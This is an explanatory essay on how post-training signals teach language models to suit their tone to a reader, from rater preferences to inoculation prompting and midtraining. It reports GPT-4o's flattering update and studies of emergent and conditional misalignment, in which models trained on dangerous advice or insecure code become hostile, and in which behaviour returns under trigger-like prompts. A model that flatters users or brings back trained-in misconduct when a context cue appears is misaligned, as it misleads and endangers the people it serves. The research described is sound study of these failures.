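Post-training can discourage a model from making remarks about a colleague's weight that people usually keep to themselves. If the model writes "You've filled out" and a rater rejects the reply, the model becomes less likely to write it again. Whether it also learns which readers would mind such a remark depends on what the rater knew about the reader and how much of that information the model received.

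According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's base model first learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then writes its own replies, which OpenAI scores on whether they are correct, safe, in line with its written rules and liked by users. Training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

### Demonstrations

The person who writes an ideal reply for the model to learn from may have only the text the model will be given. If that text is "hey dads troponin came back high lol what happens now", the writer has to guess whether the sender is a worried daughter or a nurse, and the model then learns the reply as the right one for both. If an existing model writes the reply, the new model learns the existing model's default register.

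A style learned in one context can also spread to others where it doesn't fit. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with correct answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish and in capitals too. This was a reasonable generalisation, since nothing in the training data marked the style as specific to maths. But a developer whose examples of a comforting tone all came from conversations about grief might likewise get that tone in replies about parking permits.

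Demonstrations would teach more about the audience if they came in pairs. For example, one could explain a test result to a nurse and the other could explain the same result to the patient's daughter, with each prompt describing the reader.

### Raters who don't know the user

In preference training, raters choose between two answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

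Suppose raters compare a plain answer and a technical answer to the question "What does a troponin of 60 mean?" Seventy percent picture a patient and choose the plain answer, while the other 30% picture a nurse and choose the technical one. Each rater judged sensibly for the reader they imagined, but the record shows only that the plain answer won 70 to 30.

The usual model of such choices converts this into a difference in reward of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In a standard version of the training, the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* then becomes

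π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the model's earlier behaviour, *r* is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to that behaviour. If the model used to give each answer half the time and β is 0.25, the odds of the plain answer rise to (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1. The model now gives it 97% of the time, even if nurses send 30% of the questions. Preference training can therefore turn a majority's guess about the audience into a nearly fixed register, which may be part of the reason that instruction-tuned models write in a narrower range of styles than base models do.

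When raters choose between two answers, their choices also don't record how strongly they feel. If nine raters slightly prefer a reply with a joke, and the tenth imagines a widow reading it and finds the joke cruel, the reply with the joke still wins nine to one.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested what happens when judges know more about the user. Of 3,580 requests from datasets used to test or compare models, three language models all classified 1,881 as too vague to answer well. The researchers generated follow-up questions with answers for each of these. For example, "Is coffee good for you?" might come with the question "Do you have hypertension?" and the answer "Yes".

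They then had people and AI judges compare answers from pairs of models, with and without this context. These are the results for GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Who had the context | People preferred GPT-4o | People preferred Gemini | AI judges preferred GPT-4o | AI judges preferred Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Only the judges | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
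| The judges and the models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

When given context about the user, the AI judges reached different verdicts on the same answers, but the human judges did not. The human judges preferred GPT-4o only when the models had the context as well, so their shift toward it probably reflects better answers more than better judging. They also judged only 100 requests for each pair of models, too few to establish Gemini's original lead.

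Context raised agreement among the judges by about 3 to 9 percentage points for people and 3 to 11 for AI judges. Agreement here means the average share of judges who sided with the majority. Three people who chose between two answers by tossing coins would average 75%. The human judges averaged 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it. They could also declare a tie, which lowers the figure expected by chance, but their agreement was still weak, with or without context.

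The judges' reasons changed more clearly. With context, the share about surface qualities such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. A rater with no particular reader in mind may well fall back on these qualities.

Malaviya and colleagues also asked which users GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited best. An AI judge rated the answers as most relevant to people with a basic understanding of the subject. The answers also seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users, but this finding is tentative because the AI judge's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.28 for income and 0.53 for culture. The result fits the idea that raters picture someone like themselves, but the researchers studied only how people judge answers and didn't train a model on the judgments. Much of the context they used also described the request, such as the length of answer the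 user wanted, rather than the user.

### Users who rate their own replies

Users who rate a model's replies know who the audience is because the replies are addressed to them. In April 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update of GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

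OpenAI believes that users' ratings contributed to the flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that the new signals together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no test of the ratings alone, so the case is only suggestive evidence against them.

OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its checks before the release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

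Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about a reply at the time. Someone who gets help with a furious resignation letter may be delighted that evening but regret it by Monday. The rating also leaves out the reaction of the manager to whom the letter is addressed.

User ratings also leave part of the original problem unsolved, because a thumbs-up doesn't identify the person who gave it. If a daughter and a nurse send the same message and rate the same reply differently, training averages their ratings just as it would average two raters' guesses. The model can learn from these ratings to treat the two users differently only if something else in the conversation distinguishes them.

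### Written norms

Developers can also write down how a model should speak to different people. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early 2025 version with a section on conversational style, "Be approachable", and another on formatting and delivery, "Use appropriate style".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also explained when the audience could change a default. Context can implicitly override its most flexible rules, called guidelines, so the model has to recognise the exceptions. For example, the model normally avoids swearing, but a user who asks it to talk like a realistic pirate implies that swearing is fine.

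On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. It also retired much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). One of the values, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge what people want. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

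The change makes a model's own knowledge of norms more important, because a model has to know the "relevant social norms" to follow them. Relying on that knowledge is probably safe for American manners but riskier elsewhere, such as in Algiers, since leading models underestimate how much norms differ between societies.

Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude may adapt its tone and style to the setting, but its underlying values should stay the same, as a good actor's do. Both companies therefore leave most choices of register to the model's judgment.

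Some written norms still apply to a specific audience. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI clarified in August 2026 which relational interactions are appropriate for teenagers. Such a rule works only if the model can identify the user as a teenager, which requires information the rule can't provide.

The examples in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec may matter more than its principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. For tone, it is easy to decide whether to joke in a condolence letter, but harder to decide how to reply to a widow who has just made a joke herself.

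Writing a norm down also doesn't guarantee that training will instil it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Giving the model a reason for the style

Inoculation prompting changes the training examples instead of the rules or the ratings. The developer leaves each reply unchanged but adds an instruction that accounts for an unwanted trait in the reply. After training, the developer removes the instruction.

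Tan and colleagues tried this on their Spanish answers in capitals. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before each example, trained GPT-4.1 on the result, and tested it without the instruction. It answered in English and often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn the capitals less well, but this didn't happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

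The method also worked when the two traits never appeared together. A model trained on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French used Spanish about 60% of the time. When Tan and colleagues put the instruction about Spanish before only the Spanish answers, the model reliably answered in French.

They propose that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Training changes a model more when the model gave the training text a low probability. Suppose the model answers in Spanish with probability p, which is 0.001 without the instruction to speak Spanish and 0.95 with it. The instruction then cuts the penalty for a Spanish answer from about 10 bits to about 0.07. The push towards Spanish is proportional to 1 − p, so it falls from 0.999 to 0.05. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still has to learn them.

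Higuchi and colleagues used similar reasoning to explain why labels in pretraining can stop a model from learning to infer the context. This effect is the purpose of inoculation, but it is a drawback when the developer wants the model to recognise its audience unaided.

Several of Tan and colleagues' tests support this explanation. An instruction unrelated to the trait didn't inoculate, and neither did a placebo that resembled a working instruction but didn't mention the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them.

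The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes hostile to people in general. Tan and colleagues got a similar result by training a model on answers that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model infers malice from such answers and adopts it. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the effect, apparently because the instruction explained the malice in those examples.

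Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to rude conversation in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a base model on persuasive but abusive replies to people who had posted their opinions on Reddit. When the training prompts asked for mean or harassing replies, the finished model was less abusive if nobody asked it for abuse, and its replies were slightly more persuasive. Stronger wording ("very mean and disrespectful") worked better than weaker ("harassing"). Asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work.

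In three of the paper's four experiments, a prompt that brought out the trait more strongly before training generally inoculated better against it. In the fourth, this held for one model, but the other did not respond to the prompts. Small differences in wording could also matter for no obvious reason. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

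Inoculation is appealing for teaching a model to suit its speech to an audience because it can restore missing context. A developer training a model on blunt messages between nurses could add "You are talking to a colleague on the ward", so that the model doesn't learn to be blunt with everyone. The experiments don't test this directly, because their instructions are mostly explicit requests for the trait, whereas a description of the listener only makes the trait more likely. Under the proposed mechanism, such a description would work only if the model already predicted that nurses would be blunt with each other.

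### Teaching a context before training in it

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues tested whether a model can first learn about a context from documents and then confine bad behaviour to that context. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The experiment also tests written norms, because the documents describe how AI systems behave in a particular setting and why.

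1. The researchers gave a base model with 120 billion parameters a new word for a special "quarantine" mode. They trained it on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in this mode and well outside it, mixed with the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.
2. They taught the model to hold conversations, without mentioning the mode.
3. They trained it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. A prompt before each one placed the model in quarantine mode.
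4. They tested the model without the new word, on similar requests for advice and on six broader tests of misconduct, such as deception.

They repeated the last two steps with the dangerous advice in German, in capitals, in Shakespearean English and in verse. The table averages the rate of misconduct over all five versions. For the last three rows, the prompt said the model was in the mode named in that row, using an ordinary English word instead of the new one.

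| | Dangerous advice | Broader misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining about quarantine | 49% | 41% |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

With an ordinary prompt, midtraining cut misconduct by more than half, but all four styles still spread beyond the quarantine mode. So the model had learned to tie the advice to the mode but to use the style more generally. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably knew the styles already and only had to select them, so the experiment doesn't show that a new skill would spread the same way.

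The meaning of the documents explained only part of the drop in misbehavior. In some control documents, the mode made the AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, and in others it changed nothing. Models trained on these controls also misbehaved less than untreated models, by about 9 percentage points on advice and 13 on the broader tests.

The method was also fragile. It worked inconsistently on a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it reduced the broader misconduct but not the dangerous advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method on the 120-billion-parameter model, so size may not be the only reason it did worse on the others. Adding documents didn't always help, and misconduct rose again with six times as many. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than this method on dangerous advice and about as well on the rest.

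The leak in the last three rows is the most relevant result for register. The same prompts had produced almost no misconduct before the training on dangerous advice, so their wording alone did not cause it. Jan Dubiński and others had already found in 2026 that bad behaviour returns under prompts that resemble an inoculation prompt, a pattern they call conditional misalignment. Tan and colleagues also saw this pattern when the prompt "You write insecure code" produced general hostility in a model they had inoculated.

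Some of this leakage is the kind of generalisation needed to suit speech to an audience. A model that has learned how nurses talk on a ward should treat an ambulance crew's break room as a similar setting. But O'Brien and colleagues trained models by rewarding dangerous advice, and found that telling such a model it was *not* in the special mode often triggered the advice, though this varied a good deal between training runs. The models were partly responding to the mention of the mode rather than to the meaning of the sentence. A chatbot with the same habit might use ward humour with a widow because she had written that she was *not* a nurse.

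### Showing the same behaviour in two contexts

If every training example carries the inoculation prompt, the model never practises the wanted behaviour without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) proposed a remedy for data in which most examples contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait but a few contain only the wanted one. In one of their six experiments, the wanted trait was writing in French and the unwanted trait was writing in capital letters.

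They gave the clean examples, 5% of the data, varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up 25% of the training. They put the inoculation prompt before every other example. In all six experiments, the unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts than it did after plain inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. The unwanted trait still appeared under unrelated prompts more often than it did after training on clean examples alone, but that training used 20 times as many clean examples.

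Repetition explains only part of the improvement, because plain inoculation with the same repeated examples did worse. Varying the prompts also helped. One unwanted trait, a poetic style, leaked more than under plain inoculation when the clean examples all had the same ordinary prompt, and less when their prompts varied. The clean examples also had to contain the wanted behaviour. When they contained neither French nor capitals, the model hardly spoke French without the special prompt.

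If training examples show a behaviour only with an instruction, a model can't learn from them which features of the behaviour depend on the instruction. If the examples include French both with and without the instruction, but capitals only with it, the model can learn that only the capitals depend on it. Bell's newsreaders provided a similar comparison by reading the same news on two stations.

The practical difficulty is sorting the examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found that the unwanted trait leaked considerably more when they let mixed examples into the clean set, while inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. Sorting for tact would be harder than sorting for capitals, which a program can count, because somebody would have to decide which blunt remarks had suited their listeners, and the raters in other studies often disagreed about such questions.

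### Feedback on the model's own conversations

A model that learns from reactions to its own replies can practise recovering from its mistakes. OpenAI's reinforcement learning does this for each reply separately. But a listener's reaction often comes in the next message, as when the student in Curaçao answered a Spanish question with "Speak Papiamentu!" The model can learn from that complaint only if the training connects it to the earlier choice of language.

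The picture games that trained models to be brief are a simple example. A short but confusing description would have done badly, so the training signal reflected whether the listener understood, without a rater having to imagine it.

Training on pairs of replies replaces the partner's reaction with a rule about what the partner would want. Oh and colleagues used such pairs for choice of language, and Kou and colleagues did so for dialect.

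Rewards can also accidentally affect which language a model uses. Oh and colleagues found that models trained to produce answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, replied in English more often than related models tuned on people's preferences. They suspect that the models are more likely to reach a correct answer in English. If so, a reward that contained no information about the user still changed the language of the replies.

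Telling the models to decide on a language before answering didn't solve the problem either. When Oh and colleagues tried this, most of the models chose worse on the simpler requests. Over 92% of the answers were in the language the model had decided on, so the mistakes came mainly from the decision. A reward for the finished answer would affect that decision only indirectly.

A simulated partner could react to thousands of conversations cheaply, but it would usually be another language model. If it plays an old man or a Nigerian customer as a stereotype, a chatbot trained on its reactions will learn the stereotype. Real partners avoid this problem but may reward flattery, as some ChatGPT users apparently did. It might be better to reward the outcome, such as whether the listener could act on an explanation, and then test the chatbot on kinds of listener that were not in its training.

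| Signal | What it tells the model about the audience | Evidence that models learn from it | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | What the request reveals, plus the writer's guess | GPT-4.1 picked up Spanish and capitals from maths answers | The style spread to unrelated requests |
| Raters' preferences | The raters' average guess | About 1,000 pairs improved one model's choice of language | The majority's imagined reader can win every time |
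| Users' ratings | A real user's reaction, without a description of the user | Probably contributed to the change in GPT-4o | Flattery |
| Written norms | Which contexts matter and how to behave in them | Documents about a quarantine mode reduced misconduct outside it | The model may not recognise the context |
| Instructions added to training data | A reason for the behaviour in each example | Models learned capitals without Spanish, and the reverse | Similar prompts bring the behaviour back |
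| Added instructions plus varied clean examples | Which behaviour depends on the instruction | Less leakage in all six experiments | Sorting errors increase leakage |
| Reactions in conversation | How a partner responds to the model's own words | Training in picture games to be brief with a repeated partner | Rating each reply at once misses later harm |
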